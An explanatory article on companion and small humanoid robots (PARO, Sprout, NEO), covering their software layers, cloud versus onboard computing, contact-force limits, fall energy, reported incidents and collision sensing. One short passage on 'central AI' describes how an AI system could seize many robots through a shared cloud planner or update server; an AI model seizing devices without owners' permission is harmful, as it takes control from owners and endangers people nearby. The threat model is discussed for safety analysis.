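# Companion robots and the safety of small robots that live close to people

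## What is a companion robot, and what is inside one?

A companion robot is made to keep a person company or help them at close range, usually in a home, care home or school. Companion robots range from a furry seal that reacts to stroking to a machine as tall as an adult that folds laundry. All of them have sensors, motors and a computer. A growing number also use a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, so that people can talk to them in ordinary sentences.

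### The kinds, from seals to humanoids

Robotic pets are the simplest companion robots. PARO is a Japanese robot shaped like a baby seal, Aibo is Sony's robot dog, and Lovot, from the Japanese firm Groove X, is a soft creature on wheels. They weigh a few kilograms, respond to touch and voice, and do no chores. Researchers at Monash University who study how households adopt robots list many newer ones from China, including Loona, EBO, Ropet and EMO. Makers sell some of these to families with young children, advertising storytelling, games and video calls.

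Tabletop companion robots mostly talk with people. ElliQ is a lamp-like device that stays where its owner puts it, and Hyodol is a South Korean doll. Both are for older people who live alone, and Monash University lists their purposes as companionship, medication reminders and support for wellbeing.

Small humanoids can walk up to a person and hand them something. The best documented is Sprout, from the New York firm Fauna Robotics. *Fauna Sprout* (Aldarondo, Pervan, Corbalan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that is 1.07 m tall and weighs 22.7 kg, about as tall as a five-year-old but rather heavier. It walks, kneels, crawls and picks things up with simple grippers, and a battery lasts 3 to 3.5 hours. One arm can in theory hold 1.1 kg indefinitely with the elbow bent. Fauna made the robot light, soft and weak to keep the people around it safe.

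Sprout costs $50,000, and its buyers are research laboratories, according to AP's *Amazon buys Fauna Robotics, maker of the Sprout humanoid robot* (2026). Its intended household jobs are modest, such as collecting toys or fetching food from the pantry, according to Exame's *Amazon compra startup de robô humanoide e amplia aposta em assistentes* (2026). When that article appeared in March, Amazon had not yet decided how to offer the technology to consumers. In November, Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), citing an industry newsletter, still gave the same price and kind of customer.

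Home humanoids such as NEO, from the American firm 1X, are at the upper end of the range. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025), in *NEO Home Robot*, announced it at $20,000, or $499 a month. It weighs 30 kg and can carry 25 kg and lift 68 kg. They promised that it would open doors, fetch items and turn off the lights from the first day. When the Wall Street Journal spent a day with NEO in October 2025, a person in a virtual-reality headset steered every task, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. At an early press trial, the robot needed more than a minute to get a bottle of water from the fridge, again with a human at the controls, as the Czech outlet SMARTmania reports in *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. 1X has since shown NEO ironing a shirt and watering plants in its own demonstrations. First owners can still expect only basic tasks without human help, and 1X blocks cooking at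 the start.

### How many there are

Most of the available figures are projections rather than counts. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) reports that about 2,500 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2024. It also cites a projection from the market research firm Yano Research of around 82,000 for 2026, which would be more than thirty times the 2024 figure. Both numbers cover humanoids of every kind but exclude robot seals, robot dogs and tabletop devices.

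Company figures need similar care. 1X (2026) said its Californian factory could make 10,000 NEOs a year, with plans for more than 100,000 by the end of 2027. It also said that buyers had taken the entire first year's production in five days, but SMARTmania points out that those buyers had put down a refundable $200 deposit. The first robots went to 1X's own staff to try at home, and some American customers were due to get theirs before the end of 2026, so most of what is known about humanoids in the home comes from laboratories, demonstrations and press trials. Amazon's earlier home robot, the wheeled Astro, reached only a few thousand homes, according to Newsroom America.

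### One request, step by step

Fauna has published Sprout's software design in detail, so Sprout is a good example for tracing how a companion robot handles a request such as "bring me my glasses".

A small program listens all the time for a wake phrase, "hey robot". When it detects the phrase, a speech recogniser turns the next words into text and passes them to an LLM. The LLM is the planner, the part of the software that chooses the next task or step. It can call a list of functions, known as tools, to switch from sitting to walking, go to a point on the map, nod, shake hands or speak, but it cannot move a motor itself. For the glasses, it might output "go to the bedroom table" and then a further step. Fauna supplies the tools, and each laboratory builds its own planner to use them.

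To go anywhere, the robot needs to estimate where it is. Sprout has a stereo camera that measures depth and a motion sensor like the one in a phone, and it estimates its own speed from the movement of its legs. Each of these is unreliable alone because, for example, the camera has trouble measuring the depth of a blank wall, and a foot may slip. A Kalman filter, a standard method for weighing noisy measurements against one another, merges them into one estimate of position and speed. The robot also uses the depth images to build a three-dimensional map of the rooms. A path planner then finds a route across the map to the bedroom table, avoiding any obstacles the sensors currently detect, and outputs a walking speed and direction.

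The movement model comes next. In Sprout, it is a set of neural networks, one or more for each way of moving, which Fauna trained by trial and error in simulation. The walking network takes the desired speed, the state of the joints and balance readings, and produces targets for the joints. Separate small circuit boards drive the motors towards those targets and limit the electric current.

Picking up the glasses is harder. Sprout did not launch with autonomous grasping, so a laboratory must add its own model for it or a person must steer the robot from a distance, which is called teleoperation. NEO has a network for grasping called Redwood. According to 1X, Redwood uses camera images to predict targets for the joints of the whole body and a walking velocity, and a lower-level controller converts these into the forces that each leg applies. Roboticists call a network that turns images and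 an instruction into movement a vision-language-action model.

The layers run at very different speeds. In *A Paragraph is All It Takes*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2024) connected a Unitree Go2, a general-purpose robot dog rather than a robotic pet like Aibo, to several language models that passed each other short English sentences. One model described the most interesting thing in view, another program transcribed speech, and a main LLM read the combined text and answered with commands such as "forward" or "stretch". The whole loop ran about once a second and still produced rich dog-like behaviour. At the fast end, *Your robot can’t be smart, fast, and free. Evolution solved that already*, an opinion piece on robot computing in The Next Web, allows 1 to 10 milliseconds per cycle for motor control and emergency stops, or 100 to 1,000 corrections a second.

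| What happens | Times per second | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| LLM planner reads the scene and picks an action | about 1 | Robot dog, Zhong and colleagues |
| Redwood issues new movement targets | about 5 | NEO, 1X |
| Path planner redraws the next stretch of route | 10 | Sprout, Aldarondo and colleagues |
| Filter updates position and speed | 50 | Sprout, Aldarondo and colleagues |
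| Fast movement network issues new targets | 200 | Figure's factory humanoids, The Next Web |
| Motor controller corrects a joint | 100 to 1,000 | General range, The Next Web |

A robot walking at half a metre a second covers 50 cm between decisions of a planner that runs once a second, 5 cm between updates of Sprout's route, and 5 mm or less between corrections at the joint. The language model will therefore be the last part of the machine to react if a toddler steps in the robot's way.

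### On board or on a server

Some of this computing happens on board the robot, without a network, and some happens on servers that belong to the maker or another company. The Next Web explains this split as a conflict between three goals. Designers want a robot to be smart (able to reason about an unfamiliar scene as well as the best models), fast (able to respond within the time that physical control demands) and free (able to work when the network fails). According to The Next Web, one piece of computing hardware can offer any two of these, but not all three. The best models need data-centre hardware that no mobile robot can carry and run on a battery, so a robot that uses them depends on its connection. A model small enough to run on board is fast and free, but less capable.

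The timing half of the argument fits in one line. A control loop can run over a given path only if

L + k·σ ≤ B

where L is the average delay of the path, σ is how much that delay varies (its standard deviation), k is a safety factor, and B is the time the loop can afford. Take a connection with an average delay of 100 ms that varies by 20 ms, and a safety factor of 3. The left side comes to 160 ms. That is far too slow for motor control, with its 10 ms at most, and too slow for obstacle avoidance, to which the article gives 30 to 100 ms. A planner with one to ten seconds to spare would hardly notice. The variation does as much damage as the average, since a controller can compensate for a steady delay and not for an erratic one.

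Bandwidth and cost are also reasons to process video on the robot. One high-definition camera produces about 1.5 gigabits of raw video a second. Sending each of its 30 frames a second to a cloud model would take about 2.6 million model calls a day, compared with perhaps a few hundred if the robot sent only planning requests.

Real robots follow this division fairly closely. Sprout computes its balance, map and route on board. For speech, Fauna has integrated Sprout most closely with two outside providers, which reduces the load on the robot's own computer, though a laboratory can run speech locally instead. The robot dog's main LLM ran on a remote server. 1X says NEO runs Redwood on board so that the robot can also work in basements, gardens and homes with patchy internet. To fit on the robot's computer, Redwood has only 160 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network),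 while large language models have billions.

For motor control, the conflict is "closer to a law" than to a passing limitation, as the article claims, because no improvement in AI shortens the trip to a data centre and back. The case is weaker for planning, where "smart" means as good as the best model in existence, and finding a pair of glasses may not require that. The division between onboard and remote computing is also changing. In the design that The Robot Report described, NEO's language model for voice control ran off board. The launch announcement described a built-in one, and 1X now says that the robot's own computer handles perception, reasoning and decisions without heavy use of the cloud. SMARTmania reports that even when NEO works by itself, it sometimes sends sensor data to the company's servers to complete a task.

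Larger models also take longer to run, wherever they run. 1X's newer system first generates a short video of how a task should look, then converts the video into movements. It uses a model of 14 billion parameters and takes about 11 seconds per attempt, according to TestingCatalog's *1x unveils 1xwm world model for neo robot platform*. A network delay of a tenth of a second would add only about 1% to that time.

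The Next Web sensibly concludes that a robot must be designed to stay just as safe when its connection drops, even if it becomes less clever.

### Who can give it orders

NEO's owner can speak to it, set chores in an app, or steer it with a headset from anywhere in the world. Remote operators, who are 1X employees in the United States and whom the company calls Experts, can also control it. According to SMARTmania, the owner must schedule the session and then let the operator connect, after which the lights at the robot's ears change colour. What the operator sees in the home is a separate privacy question. Sprout's operators can also watch the robot work by itself and take over when it starts to fail.

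The maker has slower and deeper control through over-the-air updates, which deliver new software to the robot by radio or internet. After an update, the robot may respond differently to the same sentence from the owner. Where the planner is an LLM on a server, the LLM also sends the robot commands, many times an hour. When the owner says "bring me my glasses", the LLM determines the steps that the robot carries out.

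In Sprout, the teleoperation headset, autonomous software and test tools all request movement changes through one interface, and the same built-in safety checks apply to all of them. NEO's lower controller similarly accepts commands from either a human operator or Redwood. Sharing an interface is sensible because it puts the limits in one place, but anyone who gains access to it can move the robot as far as those limits allow.

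### Three senses of "central AI"

From here on, "central AI" means one AI system that commands or could command many separate robots, wherever that system runs. The term can refer to three different situations.

In the mildest case, a shared cloud model serves many robots by design. The server behind the robot dog handled only one robot, but the same setup could handle a thousand. Customers get a better planner than their robots could run onboard, but a single fault or bad instruction in the model can affect every home at once.

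Another part is the maker's fleet management. A fleet is all the robots of one maker or operator that share servers, software or keys. 1X uses what NEO learns in sessions with its Experts to improve the model that every NEO runs on, and sends out the results as updates. The servers that do this don't need to contain any AI, but whoever controls them effectively controls the whole fleet, and a single factory can add 10,000 identical robots to a fleet each year.

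The last sense, the one that worries people, is an AI system seizing robots without permission from their owners or makers. A shared cloud planner or an update server would be an efficient way in, because each already has access to many robots that an intruder would otherwise have to break into one by one. A robot that works without a cloud planner can't be seized through one, but it could still be seized through the update server for as long as it accepts its maker's updates.

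## How can a small robot injure a person, and what keeps the force low?

A companion robot poses mostly the same physical dangers as any moving object in a crowded room. These dangers depend far more on the robot's weight, speed and shape than on its intelligence.

### The ways it can happen

A moving arm or a walking robot can bump into someone, who then recoils, or clamp them against a wall, a table or another part of the robot's body so that they can't get away. Engineers call a bump transient contact and clamping quasi-static contact. The industrial definitions, which Certifico reproduces, distinguish the two by whether the body part can pull back. Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots, which makes robot arms, said at a 2016 safety conference that people can take a high load in a brief knock, but squeezing can badly damage a trapped hand, according to Control Design's *Robots allowed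 contact with humans under new collaborative specification*.

Two-legged robots can also fall on people. They use power even to stand still, so a flat battery or a crashed program can make one fall on a child playing at its feet. With the smallest robots, the danger is usually that a person will fall over the robot. A robot pet that weighs a few kilograms can hardly knock anyone over, but an older person can trip over it on the way to the bathroom at night. For someone with brittle bones, such a fall may be worse than any blow from the robot, and soft padding does not prevent it.

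Fingers and hair can get caught where a limb folds or a wheel turns inside its housing. The force there can be much greater than at the hand, because a motor exerts more force closer to the joint it turns. *Fauna Sprout* lists a theoretical maximum load of 11.2 kg for one arm with the elbow bent, for less than ten seconds. That is about 110 newtons (N) at the hand (one newton is roughly the weight of a small apple). The same motor would exert about ten times that force on a finger in the crook of the elbow, a tenth as far from the joint.

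The battery is a separate hazard because lithium-ion cells can catch fire if they overheat or a fall crushes them. Sprout's standard battery holds about 234 watt-hours, roughly as much as four laptop batteries, and the extended one holds twice that. Fauna relies on a commercial battery management system to keep the cells within safe limits, and Sprout beeps and pulses orange lights when its motors get too hot.

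Parts can also come off a robot. Sprout's head accepts standard interlocking toy bricks as decoration, and a loose brick is a choking hazard for a toddler. A more extreme case involved the H2-X, a humanoid that the Chinese firm Unitree promotes for security patrols. It lost its balance landing a sideways jump at a public show, and its right lower leg came off at the joint, according to Lebanon24's *روبوت يستعرض مهاراته القتالية… فتُخلع ساقه أمام الجمهور!* (2026).

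A gentle robot may also be holding something dangerous. Nelson Shea asked her audience whether a robot too weak to hurt anyone would still be acceptable if its job was to handle a knife. Limiting the robot's force does little to prevent injury in that case, because a sharp knife can cut with very little force.

### How fast may a robot bump into someone?

The usual starting point for contact limits is ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for cobots, the industrial robot arms that work beside people without a fence. The International Organization for Standardization published it in 2016, and its limits are now part of ISO 10218-2:2025, a safety standard for industrial robot installations. Neither document was written for homes, but the physics of a collision is the same there.

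Power and force limiting means keeping a robot so weak, light or slow that contact stays below set injury or pain limits. The US standards agency NIST describes it as a function that stops the robot if a contact exceeds any force or pressure limit. Stopping after contact is too late to prevent the first few milliseconds of a blow, so the robot must already be moving slowly enough to stay within those limits.

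The model behind the speed limit is simple. It treats the body part as a mass with a spring in front of it, and the robot as a second mass that runs into the spring. At the moment of greatest compression, all the energy of their relative motion, ½μv², has gone into the spring, which then holds ½F²/k. Setting the two equal gives the highest permitted relative speed:

v = F / √(μk), with 1/μ = 1/m_person + 1/m_robot

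F is the force limit for the body part, and k is the body part's stiffness. Each mass is an effective mass, which is the mass that takes part in the collision at the point of contact. The reduced mass, μ, combines the two and is always smaller than either.

For a bump to an adult's chest, the usual values are a force limit of 280 N, a stiffness of 25 N per millimetre and an effective body mass of 40 kg. Inmotion's vendor page *Cobot Safety* advises product designers to check such values against the current text of the standard. For a robot with an effective mass of 3 kg, μ is 2.8 kg, and the formula gives a maximum speed of 280 / √(2.8 × 25,000), or about 1.1 m/s. The table also covers heavier robots.

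| Effective mass of the robot | Reduced mass μ | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 kg | 2.8 kg | 1.06 m/s |
| 10 kg | 8.0 kg | 0.63 m/s |
| 22.7 kg (all of Sprout) | 14.5 kg | 0.47 m/s |
| 30 kg | 17.1 kg | 0.43 m/s |
| Far heavier than the person | 40 kg | 0.28 m/s |

Increasing a robot's mass tenfold, from 3 to 30 kg, cuts the permitted speed only by a factor of 2.5, because a heavy robot pushes the person away as well as compressing their chest. The row for Sprout is a worst case, in which the whole robot walks into someone as one rigid body. A swinging arm has a much lower effective mass. Still, even a light humanoid would have to stay below half a metre a second, a slow walk, if nothing softened the contact.

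With equal masses and speeds, a bump to the skull produces about 2.4 times the force of one to the chest, because the skull is stiffer and force rises with the square root of stiffness. Inmotion lists stiffness values from 10 N/mm for the abdomen to 150 N/mm for the skull. For most of the body, the 2016 specification sets the limits for brief bumps at twice those for clamping, but it does not raise them for the skull, forehead or face. This matters at home, where the arms of a robot of Sprout's height are at about the level of a toddler's head.

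The shape of the contact also matters. DGUV (2019), a report for Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains how a pressure limit and a force limit work together. The permitted force is the pressure limit multiplied by the contact area, up to the force limit. Suppose the pressure limit is 200 N per square centimetre and the force limit is 280 N. A corner that touches 0.2 cm² of skin may then press with only 40 N, while anything that touches 1.4 cm² or more may press with the full 280 N. Rounding off an edge can therefore protect a person as much as slowing the robot down.

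### Where the limits come from

The limits in the specification come largely from a pain study at the University of Mainz. Researchers there tested 100 people to set force and pressure limits for 29 areas of the body, according to the Association for Advancing Automation's *ISO/TS 15066 Explained*. The limits were meant to keep accidental contact with a robot from causing pain or injury. They are cautious for the people they cover, since pain usually starts well before tissue damage.

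The German research institute Fraunhofer IFF later ran studies with more than 100 volunteers from 2015 to 2019. It used a pendulum for impacts and an algometer, a device that presses on the skin with a measured force, for pinching. DGUV (2021) reports that the studies produced limits for both kinds of contact at all 29 places on the body. According to a companion DGUV publication, the researchers also had to derive new stiffness values from the same data to assess contacts correctly. They approximated the body's response with several straight segments instead of one. The formula above is therefore a simplification, because it treats living tissue as a spring with a single constant, k. If k is wrong by a factor of two, the permitted speed is wrong by about 40%.

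A bigger problem for companion robots is that the limits assume a healthy adult at work who knows the robot is there, and the definitions use the word "operator". In the formula, a child's low body mass reduces the force of a bump at a given speed, because a light person recoils sooner. But the table has no force limit or stiffness for a three-year-old's ribs, or for the thin skin and weak bones of a ninety-year-old. Putting adult values into the formula would produce a precise figure that doesn't apply to them. The formula also doesn't cover what happens after the bump, such as an unsteady person losing their balance even though the contact was painless.

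Even for factories, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) similarly treats the specification as a baseline whose assumptions need careful interpretation, because safety depends on the task and the surroundings. ISO has drafted a broader report, *Safety of machinery* (2025), on contact between people and the moving parts of machines in general.

### When the robot falls

A standing robot stores energy equal to

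E = m × g × h

where m is its mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²) and h is the height of its centre of mass. If Sprout's centre of mass is halfway up, the result is 22.7 × 9.8 × 0.535, or about 120 joules. A humanoid of 70 kg and 1.7 m has about 580 joules on the same assumption, or 620 if its centre of mass is at 0.9 m.

The chest in the earlier example absorbs only 1.6 joules at its limit, about as much energy as a bag of sugar gains by falling 16 cm. Sprout's 120 joules is about 75 times that. This comparison overstates the danger of a fall, because the chest limit marks the start of pain, and the floor and the robot's own joints absorb much of the energy in a real fall. Walking slowly keeps a bump within the limits but makes almost no difference to a fall, where the speed comes mostly from the robot's height. The head of a robot that topples like a rigid pole reaches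 √(3gH), where H is its full height, which is 5.6 m/s for Sprout and 7.1 m/s for the larger robot.

The energy of a fall rises steeply with a robot's size. If a robot is made s times larger in every direction from the same materials, its mass grows by a factor of s³. Its centre of mass is also s times higher, so the energy of a fall grows by a factor of s⁴, or sixteen times for a robot twice as tall. A Sprout enlarged to 1.7 m would weigh about 91 kg and fall with about 760 joules. The 70 kg humanoid falls with less energy because it is lighter for its height than the enlarged Sprout.

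In a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, advised people to stay at least 3 metres away from any full-size walking robot. His reasons include both the robot's weight and how it balances. Human legs are springy, and their tendons store energy at one step and return it at the next. Today's humanoids are stiff, and powerful motors keep them upright by pumping energy into the body whenever it starts to tip. While the feet are on the ground, the legs dissipate that energy within a few hundred milliseconds. If the robot falls, the energy stays in the legs, which swing freely and hit anyone in the way with fast-moving metal.

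Brooks uses the cube of the robot's height rather than the fourth power. He calculates that a robot twice as tall has eight times the mass, and so eight times the energy when it makes the same movements. He adds that the true figure may be higher, because a leg's strength grows only with its cross-section and a large robot therefore needs disproportionately thick legs. His figure covers only the energy of movement, while the fourth power also accounts for the greater distance a taller robot falls. Both support his main point that feeling safe beside a half-size humanoid, as he has, does not show that a full-size one is safe.

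A comment below the essay appears to come from Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit. Brooks says he was once far too close to a Digit when it fell. The commenter wrote that control software can now imitate springy legs, and that keeping robots in a separate work area is an accepted practice. No flat has room for a fenced-off work area, however. The commenter also predicted that a robot that could safely leave that area in a factory was 24 months away, and called this timeline conservative. Brooks replied that he doubted it would happen that soon. The two years end in about autumn 2027.

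Other makers have changed the body instead. *Fauna Sprout* names Reflex Robotics and Sunday Robotics among those that use wheels or half-humanoid designs, giving up some agility for simplicity. Brooks expects many "humanoids" to do the same, and he considers wheeled robots inherently safer because they don't topple when the power fails. They can't climb stairs, though. Fauna kept the legs and made the robot small, and its report cites Brooks's essay in support of that choice. Sprout can fall and get up again, but Fauna presents controlled falling mainly as a way to protect the grippers, and that doesn't show a person underneath would be unharmed.

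### How Sprout keeps the force low

Low mass helps the most because it reduces the energy of every bump and fall. Fauna chose each motor to suit its joint instead of using oversized ones throughout, and used simulation to find weight it could remove without weakening the structure. The lighter design has less strength, which is why one Sprout arm can hold only a light load for long. NEO is also light, but its advertised lift of 68 kg corresponds to about 670 N at the hands, several times the 140 N that the industrial limits allow for clamping an adult's chest. Because its motors can exceed that limit, a robot that strong has to rely on its control system to keep the force low.

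Padding spreads the contact over a larger area, which lowers the pressure, and acts as a second spring in series with the person's body. The stiffnesses combine as 1/k = 1/k_body + 1/k_padding. If the padding is as soft as the chest, the combined stiffness halves and the permitted speed rises by 41%, from 0.47 to 0.66 m/s for a rigid body of Sprout's mass. The padding would have to be thicker than 11 mm, because a force of 280 N compresses it by that much and fully compressed foam no longer cushions. Fauna describes Sprout's outer panels as soft and deformable but gives no stiffness for them.

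Sprout's motors also yield when someone pushes a limb, a property called backdrivability. Many robot motors turn quickly and drive the joint through gears, which make the joint harder to move from outside. A gear ratio of N to 1 makes the motor's inertia feel N² times larger at the joint. The increase is 100 times at a ratio of 10 and 10,000 times at a ratio of 100, which makes even a thin arm hard to push. Low gear ratios avoid this, but they need motors that produce more torque (turning force) for their size.

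Fauna also trained the movement networks to yield when pushed. In simulation, disturbances pushed the robot, and the reward favoured staying stable while resisting as little as possible. This is meant to stop the robot from shoving back when a child leans on it. This behaviour is learned, so it is only as reliable as the training, whereas a low gear ratio works even if the software has crashed.

A small motor can deliver only so much torque, and that is the only one of Sprout's torque and force limits that a bad software update couldn't change. Sprout also limits electric current and power in the layers below the movement networks, and a separate safety processor can enforce limits even when the main computer has failed. Software caps the grippers' force at 12 N at the fingertips, about the weight of a litre of milk and a small glass. *Fauna Sprout* doesn't give the force the gripper motor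 could exert without that cap.

To keep joints from trapping fingers, a designer can make each gap either too narrow for the smallest finger to enter at any point in the movement, or wide enough for a finger even when the joint is fully closed. Gaps that start wide and end narrow trap fingers, so the designer has to check the whole range of movement, not just the resting pose. Hair gets through almost any gap, so the joint needs a continuous cover to keep it out. Fauna says it minimised pinch points, and Fox News adds that the design avoids sharp edges, but neither gives any gap sizes.

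All of this is the maker's own description. It makes sense as engineering, and the small size and weight are easy to check, but whether the contact forces are as low as intended has to be measured. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with a Movable Object* explains how to measure the force and pressure of an impact and compare them with the limits. In *Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Additional Padding*, Schneider, Seizmeir and colleagues (2021) studied how padding affects the permitted speed of one industrial robot and invited others to repeat the test on their own robots. Fauna's report contains no impact tests of this kind, though for a robot meant to stand next to children they would be more informative than any list of soft materials.

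### Injuries and near misses

The reported incidents mostly involve humanoids performing in public, and most reports rely on videos. In June 2026, a video spread of a Unitree G1 in a clown wig kicking a boy in the stomach during a show at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang. He was not seriously hurt, but his mother complained that the staff reacted slowly, according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026), which cites Shanghai Daily. Futurism's *Robot in Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Small Child* notes that the G1 weighs about 32 kg and that its joints can produce over 100 newton-metres of torque. Its weight is much closer to Sprout's than to a full-size humanoid's, but it is far more athletic than Sprout. In September, another robot in China kicked its own developer during a demonstration and knocked the remote control out of his hand. He was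 unhurt, according to Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026), which cites Reuters.

Several other cases fit Brooks's account of what happens after a fall. Earlier in 2026, a G1 lost its balance in front of a crowd, thrashed on the ground and gave a man a bloody nose, according to Futurism. NDTV describes a robot that tripped at a school sports day in May and kept throwing kung-fu kicks while the other performers backed away. At the World Robot Conference in Beijing, a humanoid lost its remote connection, collapsed on its back and jerked so violently that staff had to pin it down to switch it off. That account comes from an opinion column in Mint (2026), so it deserves some caution. The G1 is one of the smaller humanoids, so the bloody nose is evidence against reading Brooks's warning to mean that smaller humanoids are safe.

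Three restaurant workers in Cupertino, California, had to restrain a dancing robot that was slapping a table and sending chopsticks and sauce flying, as seen in FOX LA's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant*. One of them was apparently searching for the controls in a phone app, according to Jacobs, in *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance*. Nobody was hurt. The restaurant denied that the robot had malfunctioned. It said staff had moved the robot closer to a table than usual at a guest's request, and that the lack of space affected its movements, according to SFist's *Viral Video of Dancing Robot Going Nuts In Restaurant Was From Cupertino* (2026). If so, the incident is more relevant to homes, because a robot that is only safe with a clear space around it is not safe in a living room.

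It is hard to tell from a video why a robot moved as it did. In a shop in Saratov, Russia, a customer pushed a humanoid, which then moved towards him with its legs kicking until people wrestled it to the floor. Viewers saw this as revenge, but Adevărul lists more ordinary explanations, including a programmed reaction, contact sensors and a person at a remote control. Kiến Thức's *Robot Nga gây tranh cãi khi lao về phía khách hàng* suggests that an attempt to regain balance can look like an attack, and it explains why such a robot is difficult to stop safely. If the motors cut out at the first contact, the robot may fall on someone, and if they stay on, a faulty controller can keep the limbs swinging. Emergency stops have to be designed for both dangers, which is one reason to give a robot a body that can fall without doing much harm.

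These reports show that a humanoid of about 30 kg can hurt a bystander, and that bystanders get within reach. They can't be used to estimate how likely an injury is, because they include no measured speeds or forces, and a viral video doesn't show how many hours similar robots ran without trouble. They also contain almost nothing about robot seals, tabletop devices or Sprout.

The most serious claim comes from a lawsuit about larger robots. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, an American maker of humanoid robots, sued the company in federal court in California in 2025. He alleges that Figure dismissed him after he warned its chief executive, Brett Adcock, and its chief engineer that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Gruendel also claims a malfunctioning robot cut a gash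 a quarter of an inch (about 6 mm) deep into a steel refrigerator door, and that the company gutted a safety plan it had shown to investors. Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations are false.

These claims come from one side in a dispute over a firing, and Figure contests them. Even if the gash is real, its depth alone is not enough to calculate the force on a skull. That calculation would also require the arm's speed and effective mass, and the shape of the edge that struck the door. Figure could measure all three with ordinary test equipment and publish the results before the case is decided.

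## What must the robot sense, and who else sees the data?

A light, soft body limits the harm from a collision, and sensors are there to prevent the collision or end it quickly. The robot has to detect people before it reaches them and sense when it is touching someone. It also has to measure its own state, including its joint angles, tilt, motor temperatures and battery charge, because a robot that misjudges its tilt will fall over even if it has good cameras.

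### Detecting people before contact

No single sensor detects people reliably in an ordinary home. The table shows how the common types cope with four everyday situations.

| Sensor | Child lying on the floor | Glass door | Darkness | Person under a blanket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | May miss an unusual pose | Often misses the glass | Fails | May miss the person |
| Depth camera | Detects a low shape, if the floor is in view | Measures what is behind the glass | Works if it projects its own infrared light | Detects a shape, not a person |
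| Lidar sweeping one level | Misses anything below its beam | Mostly measures what is behind the glass | Works | Detects a shape at beam height |
| Capacitive skin | Works within a few centimetres | Unreliable | Works | A thick blanket may keep the body out of range |
| Tactile skin | Works only on contact | Works only on contact | Works | Works, if the pressure gets through |
| Joint torque | Works only on contact | Works only on contact | Works | Works, if the push is strong enough |

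Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser light. Simple versions scan the beam in one horizontal plane, so a baby on the floor can lie entirely beneath it. Both lidar and depth cameras fail to detect glass because most of the light passes through it, so the robot maps a glass door as an open passage. The robot detects a blanket as a solid shape and will steer around it, but it may not recognize what the shape is, and a robot that collects laundry might try to pick it up.

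Robots mostly tell a person from a cushion by using neural networks that find the joints of a human body in a camera image. In *Humanoid robots*, a set of lecture slides from the Czech Technical University, Hoffmann (2024) asks whether such a system could pass a safety assessment. Machinery standards grade safety functions from performance level a (lowest) to e (highest), and the industrial robot standard he quotes requires level d. Airskin, a touch-sensitive cover for robot arms, has level e. Hoffmann puts a question mark beside the RealSense depth camera and the OpenPose body-tracking network, and writes that "good solutions working 99.9% of the time are not good enough here".

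A network that checks ten images a second and is right 99.9% of the time makes 36 mistakes an hour. One missed image would hardly matter, because the next arrives a tenth of a second later. But mistakes tend to come in runs, since whatever hides a child in one image usually hides the child in the next.

Sensor skin is simpler and easier to certify, but it protects people only from the parts of the robot it covers. Capacitive skin works like a touchscreen and responds to a body a few centimetres away, while tactile skin responds to pressure. According to Al Bayan's *بأوتار صناعية.. «1X» تطور يداً روبوتية تنافس حركة الإنسان*, NEO's fingers measure pressure, the place of contact and sideways force, and can detect an object starting to slip. These finger sensors help NEO hold a glass, but they can't detect its elbow touching a child.

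### Detecting contact without skin

A robot can detect a touch almost anywhere on its body without any skin. It calculates the motion that its motors should produce, compares this with the motion it measures, and treats the difference as a force from outside. Engineers call this calculation a momentum observer. It began as a way to find faulty motors, in a 2003 paper by De Luca and Mattone. De Luca, Haddadin and colleagues then used it to detect collisions with a lightweight arm in 2006, in work that *Safe Collision and Clamping Reaction for Parallel Robots During Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) cites. In words:

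estimated outside force = gain × (measured momentum − momentum expected from the known forces and the current estimate)

For a single joint that starts at rest, the equation is

r = K × [p − ∫(τ_motor − τ_known + r) dt]

Here r is the estimated outside torque, K is the gain, and p is the momentum, which is the joint's inertia times its measured speed. τ_motor is the motor's torque, and τ_known is the part of it that goes into overcoming gravity, friction and other effects in the robot's model. The method needs no measurement of acceleration, which is usually noisy. If the model is accurate, the estimate follows the true torque with a short delay, as *Collision Isolation and Identification Using Proprioceptive Sensing for Parallel Robots* (2023) derives:

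dr/dt = K × (τ_outside − r)

Suppose the gain is 50 per second and the robot stops when the estimated torque exceeds 2 newton-metres (Nm). A sudden push of 25 N on the forearm, 40 cm from the joint, produces 10 Nm, and the estimate crosses the threshold in about 5 milliseconds. A push of 6.25 N at the same point takes about 32 milliseconds. A push of 4.75 N never triggers a stop because it produces only 1.9 Nm.

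Lowering the threshold would catch lighter touches but cause more false alarms. Friction changes as a joint warms up, and a one-litre bottle of water held 40 cm from the joint adds nearly 4 Nm, which the robot would mistake for a collision unless its model included the bottle. The observer can also miss a finger trapped close to a joint, where the danger is greatest. A force of 50 N on a finger 4 cm from the elbow's axis produces only 2 Nm. The robot could therefore squeeze the finger quite hard before detecting it, so the joints still need covers.

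If a robot has several joints, the pattern of torques also helps to locate the contact. *Real Time Collision Detection and Identification for Robotic Manipulators* (2018) explains that each joint's signal stays near zero while an arm moves freely, and that a collision changes the signals of the joints between the base and the point of contact. A push on the forearm affects the shoulder and elbow but not the wrist. Legs complicate this, because the floor pushes on them at every step and the robot has to distinguish that force from a person's push.

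Cheaper robots may lack good torque measurements. *Collision detection and identification for a legged manipulator* (2022) cites a contact observer for Pepper, a wheeled humanoid companion robot, that uses discrepancies in joint position instead.

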